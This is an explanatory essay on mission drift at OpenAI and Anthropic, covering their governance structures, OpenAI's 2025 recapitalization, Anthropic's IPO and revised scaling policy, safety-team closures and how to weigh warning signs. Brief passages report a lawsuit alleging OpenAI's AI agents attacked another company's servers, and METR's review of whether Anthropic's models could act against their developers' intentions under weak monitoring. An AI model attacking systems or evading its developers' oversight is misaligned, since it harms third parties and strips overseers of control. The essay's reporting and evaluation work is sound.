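# Mission drift at AI labs founded for safety, and what to check before joining one

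## What mission drift is, and how OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI and Anthropic are American frontier labs, the industry's term for companies that build some of the most capable general AI models. The founders of both promised that safety and public benefit would come before profit. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic with safe development as its declared purpose. Both have since raised very large sums from investors, and they compete for customers, staff and computing power. Critics say that commercial pressure has weakened the founding promise at OpenAI and is weakening it at Anthropic. The companies reply that they must compete to serve their missions. This section starts with OpenAI because its legal structure has changed the most.

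Mission drift is a gradual shift in what an organization pursues, away from its founding purpose and usually toward revenue or growth. The stated purpose often stays the same. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the declared missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three promise to serve humanity in much the same words, although Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed corporation. A mission statement is therefore poor evidence about drift, and assessing drift requires looking at who holds power over the organization and what they do with it.

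An organization can also openly change its mind about how to serve the same mission. A charity might conclude that donations will never pay for its research, say so, and take on investors under limits that protect its purpose. Its mission may be unchanged. But drift can consist of several such changes, each defensible, so it helps to check whether later changes kept the protections that justified earlier ones.

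An organization also cannot drift from a mission it never followed. In that case, its early years will show no decisions that sacrificed something important for the mission, and "drift" is too kind a word. OpenAI's record is mixed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, discussed below, raises the question of whether the founders were ever really committed to safe development, and finds a mix of public-spirited and profit-seeking motives from early on.

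### Why limiting shareholders may not be enough

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the way public companies abandon their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid doing harm. A bidder offers to buy it at a higher price, intending to drop the restraint. Each shareholder owns a tiny fraction, knows that one vote will not decide the sale, and so feels little responsibility for the result. Many sell, including some who preferred the company as it was. Directors anticipate this and drop the restraint themselves to keep control. The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss all move power away from ordinary shareholders, for instance to a board that shareholders cannot easily replace.

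OpenAI and Anthropic both tried remedies of this sort. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that they may have been guarding against the wrong people. A private start-up doesn't have a large body of dispersed shareholders, but it does have people it cannot operate without, above all skilled researchers and the suppliers of computing power. It has too little cash to pay them what they could demand, so it pays them partly in equity. Employees on a plain salary and suppliers waiting for an invoice to be paid have reason to prefer a stable company to a risky one, but a large stake in future profits gives them reason to prefer the risky one.

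The chapter calls such parties superstakeholders. They want what a profit-minded shareholder wants but have far more leverage, because they can cripple the company by leaving or by switching off its servers. Rules about shareholder votes can't prevent either threat, since neither requires a vote. The chapter discusses paying staff more shares when the company meets safety goals, and describes two problems with this. First, someone has to measure safety, and a board that has itself drifted could distort the measurement. Second, shares that vest (become the employee's own) after three years can't reflect a harm that appears after ten.

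### From charity to capped profit, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015, with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman among its founders and early funders. As a nonprofit, it had no shareholders. Its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, and in general only a director or a state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties.

The founders came to believe they needed much more capital to compete. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company underneath the nonprofit. Investors, later including Microsoft, could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. OpenAI also reserved control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, for the nonprofit. OpenAI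 advised investors on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." This looks like an open change in how OpenAI pursued its mission, with real protections attached. It also gave equity to employees and to Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to fire Altman, the chief executive. One director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Employees threatened to quit in large numbers. Microsoft promised jobs to all of them and played a central role in negotiating Altman's return. Meanwhile, outside investors were backing away from a deal to let employees sell shares, and considered marking the company's equity down to zero. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. When the share sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from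 $29 billion the year before.

This episode is the best evidence for the superstakeholder theory, because a board with full formal authority lost to parties who had none. It is harder to say how far money motivated those parties. Employees may have believed that Altman served the mission better than the board did, and a threat to resign looks the same whatever the motive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* itself offers the account as speculation. But the episode does show that the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was much weaker in practice than on paper.

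### The plan to end nonprofit control, and the retreat

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The board decides how to strike this balance, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out, and courts rarely second-guess its choices. The public cannot sue to enforce the benefit. Under OpenAI's plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with a philanthropic program in health care, education and science.

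Here the pressure came from conventional investors. They had reportedly balked at nonprofit control after the 2023 firing, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank. These investors didn't need votes either, because they could withhold the next round. But since they were conventional investors, the superstakeholder theory explains 2023 better than it explains 2024.

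The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could block the plan. In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked them to do so in an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). The letter points out that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but its charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. In May OpenAI backed down and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The recapitalization, which closed on October 28, 2025, replaced the capped-profit company with a PBC that issues ordinary shares, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation.

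The comparison below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group criticizes the change but acknowledges the improvements that the attorneys general obtained.

| | Capped-profit structure, 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission priority | Mission above profit throughout | Directors would at most balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
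| Nonprofit control | Control at management level | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove PBC directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No right by default | No right beyond the powers in the row above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19%; no profits above caps | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant; no profits above caps |

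### Where the mission still overrides profit

The binding terms are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, and Delaware secured nearly the same terms. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders." The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can order safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings.

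On everything else, the PBC's directors balance the mission against returns, as in any other PBC. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a matter where the two could conflict and the mission has no priority. Outsiders also cannot tell exactly which decisions count as safety and security decisions, for instance whether a military contract does. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's authority, and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives it a right of approval, but OpenAI has published neither.

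The Foundation's power to appoint directors is broader on paper. Its Class N stock gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The overlap between the two boards is a larger weakness. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, and people who appoint themselves are a weak check on themselves, however conscientious they are. The attorneys general required annual training on these divided duties and, within a year, a second director who would serve only the Foundation.

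### What the nonprofit gave up: an illustration

Whether the Foundation got a fair price depends on the real profit caps and the terms of the warrant, which OpenAI has not disclosed. As an illustration, suppose the nonprofit was due 2% of the first $1 trillion the company paid out under the old terms, and everything above that. Under the new terms, it gets a flat 26%.

If the company pays out a total of $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If it pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4.02 trillion under the old terms ($20 billion from the first trillion plus all of the remaining $4 trillion) and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. For a payout of V trillion dollars, where V is above 1, the two terms give the same amount when 0.02 + (V − 1) = 0.26V, or at a payout of about $1.32 trillion.

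The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI is ordinarily successful, and much worse in the extreme success for which OpenAI designed the caps. If these two payouts were the only possibilities, the old terms would be worth more on average once the chance of the $5 trillion outcome exceeded about 4%. The warrant narrows the gap by an unknown amount. It gives the Foundation extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which from the October 2025 valuation means roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain also argues that the warrant creates a bad incentive, because the body that is supposed to slow a dangerous release now gains from fast growth.

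OpenAI responds that the payout cannot be held fixed. It has argued that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of developing AGI, and if that is right, a company under the old terms would have had little chance of reaching $5 trillion. In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) added that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit money and technology for its own programs. This argument has some merit, since the Foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to what it calls AI resilience, and the capped-profit structure had produced little philanthropy. But although the argument supports selling ordinary shares, it does not by itself explain why the nonprofit had to lose its right to govern AGI. The critics see commercial goals "elevated from means to end" in that change.

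Critics also dispute the price. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Delaware did hire an outside financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But the announcement contains no valuation from the firm, so the public has to take the fairness of the exchange on trust.

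### The first year under the new structure

The most encouraging evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and he reported no pushback. That would be unexpected if superstakeholders controlled everything. But without knowing which models were delayed or for how long, it is impossible to say how much OpenAI gave up by waiting.

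Not For Private Gain (2026), however, reviewed each condition in September and judged OpenAI potentially in breach of three: the mission-only rule on safety, the duty to give the nonprofit adequate resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. It found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization," although the nonprofit's chief remaining power is a veto on safety grounds.

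On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge developers by behavior they can verify. His committee seat probably gives him more influence than his vote on the board, where nine of the eleven directors also govern the company.

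That arithmetic is the main complaint of the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the deal's first anniversary. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The publisher is very probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California civic groups. The report card quotes a letter the critics sent to California's attorney general in May 2026, and the quoted wording closely matches EyesOnOpenAI's (2026) description of its own letter from that month. EyesOnOpenAI campaigned against the restructuring from the start, so the grades are best read as an opponent's argument.

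The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but the actual change is narrower. Earlier tax filings by the nonprofit gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity," and the filing released in November 2025 omits "safely." The legal mission is the one in the certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum with California preserved. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, and Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, has found no public change to it since. Dropping the word from the tax filing altered nobody's duties and is a weak sign of drift.

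The courts also did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming they had. The May 2026 verdict was based on whether he had sued too late, so it is not a finding for either side on the mission. The sworn testimony from the trial, including Kolter's and Taylor's, remains useful.

Enforcement now rests largely with the attorneys general. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that safety took priority. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its safety claims and its alleged development of dangerous models, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable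 Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC, and alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety in the period before its AI agents attacked another company's servers in July. The suit relies on consumer and nuisance law, not on the 2025 conditions.

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but in June 2026 it announced a confidential filing for a stock market listing, with the timing undecided (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the concerns about safety. He also defended the company's complicated structure, saying OpenAI must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A listing would add the dispersed shareholders of Hart and Zingales's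 original theory to the employees and suppliers who already hold stakes. The Foundation should still be able to choose the directors through its Class N stock, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that this power and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

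## Whether Anthropic is drifting

Former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that very powerful AI was probably coming whether or not any one group built it. Much of the research that could make it safe needs access to the most capable models, which only frontier labs have. A lab at the frontier can also influence what competitors do and what governments expect of them. On this view, careful people should help lead AI development rather than leave it to less careful people.

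Some evidence supports the part about influence. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the safeguards that more capable models would need, and hoped that rivals would copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its announcement of the policy's third version.

But the founding argument can justify almost any commercial decision. Influence requires a place at the frontier, which requires money, so Anthropic can describe a huge funding round, a faster release or a weaker promise as serving the mission. Someone who accepts the argument still needs to know what Anthropic would refuse to do to stay at the frontier, and who could make it refuse. At any lab, it helps to find out who can overrule whom and to compare successive versions of the same promise.

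### Who can overrule whom

The most useful document for judging whether Anthropic is drifting is its S-1, the registration statement a company files before listing shares in the United States. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

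Anthropic is a PBC, as OpenAI's operating company now is, but it divides power very differently. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Share class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
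| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

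The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. In October 2026 one seat was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the four made a career in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 filing closely, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

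If the trustees believed a finished model was too dangerous to release and the chief executive wanted to release it, the Trust would have to act mainly through the directors it chose, because it has no role in day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Those directors could instruct the chief executive or replace him, and the Trust could replace any director who refused to do so. The Trust can also block some major decisions, but under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed shortly before the filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a dangerous release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told him that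 he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer even to the board.

OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic in giving its Safety and Security Committee a written power to halt a release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but no comparable public document gives it a veto. Anthropic does better on independence, because none of its trustees sits on the company's board, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also govern the company they are supposed to check.

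The Trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the Trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three who were not, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. Trustees who expected a serious conflict with management would be very unlikely to leave that seat empty for more than four months.

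The founders' share matters most for everything else because it lets them choose the three remaining directors and decide general shareholder votes, and new stock cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outside shareholders to replace the board quickly.

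Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. If Mowshowitz is right, some power over the Trust has shifted from ordinary investors to staff. A new employee could become one of those voters, so it is worth checking the "Description of Capital Stock" section of the S-1 for the required majority and the matters on which Class E can vote.

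Whether this protects the mission depends on what employees want. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and would also have a formal way to exert influence. They may care about safety far more than investors do, and many joined because of it. But employees with large shareholdings are superstakeholders, and the override gives them a say over the one body that has no stake in the share price. Amazon and Google, which hold shares and sell Anthropic computing power, are also superstakeholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

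### The promise to pause

In its 2023 RSP, Anthropic defined levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and attached a set of safeguards to each. If a model reached a level, its safeguards had to be in place. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards are not ready.

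On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now in the recommendations for the industry. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

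Anthropic still promises to delay development, but under narrower conditions. Time reported in February that the company would do so if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under the 2023 policy, missing safeguards were enough to require a delay. Now Anthropic's leaders could judge the risk significant and still continue if they decided that the company wasn't in the lead.

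Anthropic gives two main reasons. One is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. The other is that the old thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, partly because more powerful models were available before the trial ended.

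The ambiguity is real, but it explains less than it seems to. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed the worst and added the safeguards, which it says it did at reasonable cost. A company can follow a strict rule under uncertainty this way as long as the safeguards are practical. Anthropic's stronger argument is that they may not be practical at the next levels. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be cooperating by the time models became that dangerous, but they were not.

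So the 2023 promise rested on a forecast of how other people would behave, and the forecast was wrong. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly instead of defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. But it was obvious in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and a commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports one longtime critic's claim that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer toward the sirens. If they said this to people who were deciding whether to trust or join Anthropic, those people relied on a guarantee that the company could rewrite.

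The new version is also better in some ways. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how its models could cause harm, what it does to prevent this, and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, consider both requirements improvements. The requirements make it easier to see whether Anthropic is behaving well, but they don't oblige it to stop if it isn't. Anthropic says it will keep revising the policy, so a candidate should compare the current version with both earlier ones and look for sentences where "must" has become "plan to".

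### Three readings of the record

The case that Anthropic is drifting relies on the timing. Anthropic gave up the automatic pause as its models approached the levels that might have triggered it. Eight months later it filed to go public at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, up from about $4 billion when it promised the pause. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in its S-1. He also reads the filing as describing a business plan built on AI that improves AI, which Anthropic says it needs to avoid losing to its rivals. On this reading, Anthropic could drift even if everyone there still believed in the mission, because each concession kept the company at the frontier and it gradually became unable to give up that position.

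Anthropic's defenders reply that the pause was a means of making the arrival of powerful AI go better, and that it stopped making sense. The founders promised to pursue that goal, but never promised to leave the frontier on principle. A lab that stops alone loses its influence over rivals, its research on the best models and its standing with governments, while powerful AI arrives at nearly the same time. A lack of coordination undid the old policy, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has asked for that coordination. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory outside testing and giving government the power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

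Defenders can also point out that each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. The pledge weakens the founders' financial motive but doesn't remove it. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $21 billion each, so a founder who kept the pledge would still have more than $4 billion.

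A harsher view holds that there was no safety-first period to drift from. Several of the founders had worked at OpenAI on GPT-3 and on the research showing that language models improve predictably with scale, which helped start the AI race. They then created another well-funded competitor. On this view, Anthropic's safety work made it easier to hire idealistic researchers, who then helped build more capable models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Critics question how someone who believes this could accept a faster race as a side effect.

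This view is right that Anthropic probably sped AI up by adding money, talent and competition, but that doesn't mean safety never came first in any decision. Time has reported that Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. An organization that had never followed its mission would have had little reason to wait. But this was only one decision, and a company can sincerely try to be careful and still do more to speed AI up than to make it safe.

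### What Anthropic has given up

All three readings fit most of what Anthropic says, so its statements are not enough to tell which is correct. More useful evidence comes from actions that would work against the interests of a lab that did not mean what it said.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example. The US military wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals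 court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

A lab that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. The refusal may have helped Anthropic with some customers and recruits, but it could not have counted on that to outweigh a conflict with the federal government. The refusal is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the mission is only marketing. It is little evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down, because the dispute was about what customers may do with a model. In the same month, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, which was about how fast it builds the next one.

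Anthropic's openness to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, bears more directly on safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. A lab hiding serious problems would have had good reason not to grant this access a month before selling shares to the public.

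METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who reads only what Anthropic publishes will therefore probably form too favorable an impression. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, each more capable model removes some of that protection and makes the question of slowing down more pressing.

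On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic is more willing to slow down alone than the S-1 implied.

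The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its competitors have not stopped. The delay's strength as a signal depends on its cost to Anthropic rather than its benefit to the world, but that cost looks modest too. The company had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's account, and new shareholders who objected could not have outvoted the founders.

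The delay also differs from the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic promised to stop until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. Amodei gave a minimum length and an expected month. If the security and alignment work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to choose between finishing it and keeping to the schedule. That choice will be better evidence of whether Anthropic is drifting than the announcement was.

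## Warning signs in a lab's conduct, and what each one shows

Critics of frontier labs often cite closed safety teams, researchers' resignations, and pledges dropped from policies. These can happen at a sound lab too, so each is evidence of drift only to the extent that it is more likely at a drifting lab than at a sound one.

### How to weigh a sign

Suppose someone gives even odds that a lab is drifting, then learns that it has closed a safety team. Suppose also that 60% of drifting labs would close one within a few years, compared with 30% of sound labs. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) The closure is twice as likely at a drifting lab, so the odds of drift rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. A second, independent sign of the same strength doubles the odds again to 4:1, or 80%.

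Two signs are independent here if the first doesn't make the second more likely, either among drifting labs or among sound ones. A team's closure and the resignations that follow it aren't independent, because people leave closed teams at sound labs too. If a closure leads to resignations at 90% of drifting labs and 85% of sound ones, the resignations raise the odds that a lab is drifting only from 2 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1, or from 67% to 68%.

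The result also depends on the initial estimate. Someone who first put the chance of drift at one in five would raise it to only one in three after the closure. Nobody has measured these rates, and there are too few frontier labs to measure them well. But the method requires estimating how often a sound lab would do the same thing, which critics often leave out.

### Safety teams that close or run short of resources

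OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best documented case. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI smarter than all humans combined, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got anything close to that. When the team asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

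The promise was vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI could therefore have claimed that most of the computing power was still to come, but it closed the team after ten months. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman. Sutskever, who had supported the attempt, never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case OpenAI may never have taken the promise seriously.

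Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work needed to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its main research group. Holmes took this defense seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Safety researchers may well have more influence on a model if they work beside the people training it. This explains why OpenAI closed the team, but not why it had earlier refused the team's requests for chips.

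Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left by August 2024. Many of them probably left for the same reasons as Leike, so their departures add much less evidence than eight independent departures would.

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work repeatedly since then. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, and OpenAI split up the team. Fortune (2024) linked his departure to limits on what he could publish. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in February 2026 the company closed a seven-person team whose purpose was to promote its mission. Closing it probably removed no safeguard, since the team's job was not to test models.

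The July 2026 merger matters more. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, the second such move in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). An executive responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between them, and may do so before anyone more senior hears about them. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left, but OpenAI was replacing leaders throughout the company, and turnover that broad would be expected to include some safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's second-in-command and chief revenue officer left within about a month of each other, and quotes a source who called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperformers.

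It is disputed whether OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that it had, but a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biological and cyber risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The remaining dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin's article and Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, both relied on the Financial Times, so the three articles amount to one piece of evidence.

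Outsiders can't see OpenAI's organization chart, but they can read the safety test results it publishes with its major models. If the tests for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks become less thorough after July 2026, or the results appear only after release, the reorganization has probably done damage.

### Resignations and dismissals

A resignation is good evidence of drift if the person explains what the lab promised and what it did instead. Leike's resignation from OpenAI comes close. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports his statement that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, which OpenAI had publicly promised. Other people confirmed the shortage.

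Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a much vaguer letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". According to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*, Sharma said he was proud of his work, warned of many interconnected crises in the world, and planned to write poetry. Because the letter names no decision, it is weak evidence about any particular one, including Anthropic's decision later that month to loosen its promise to pause.

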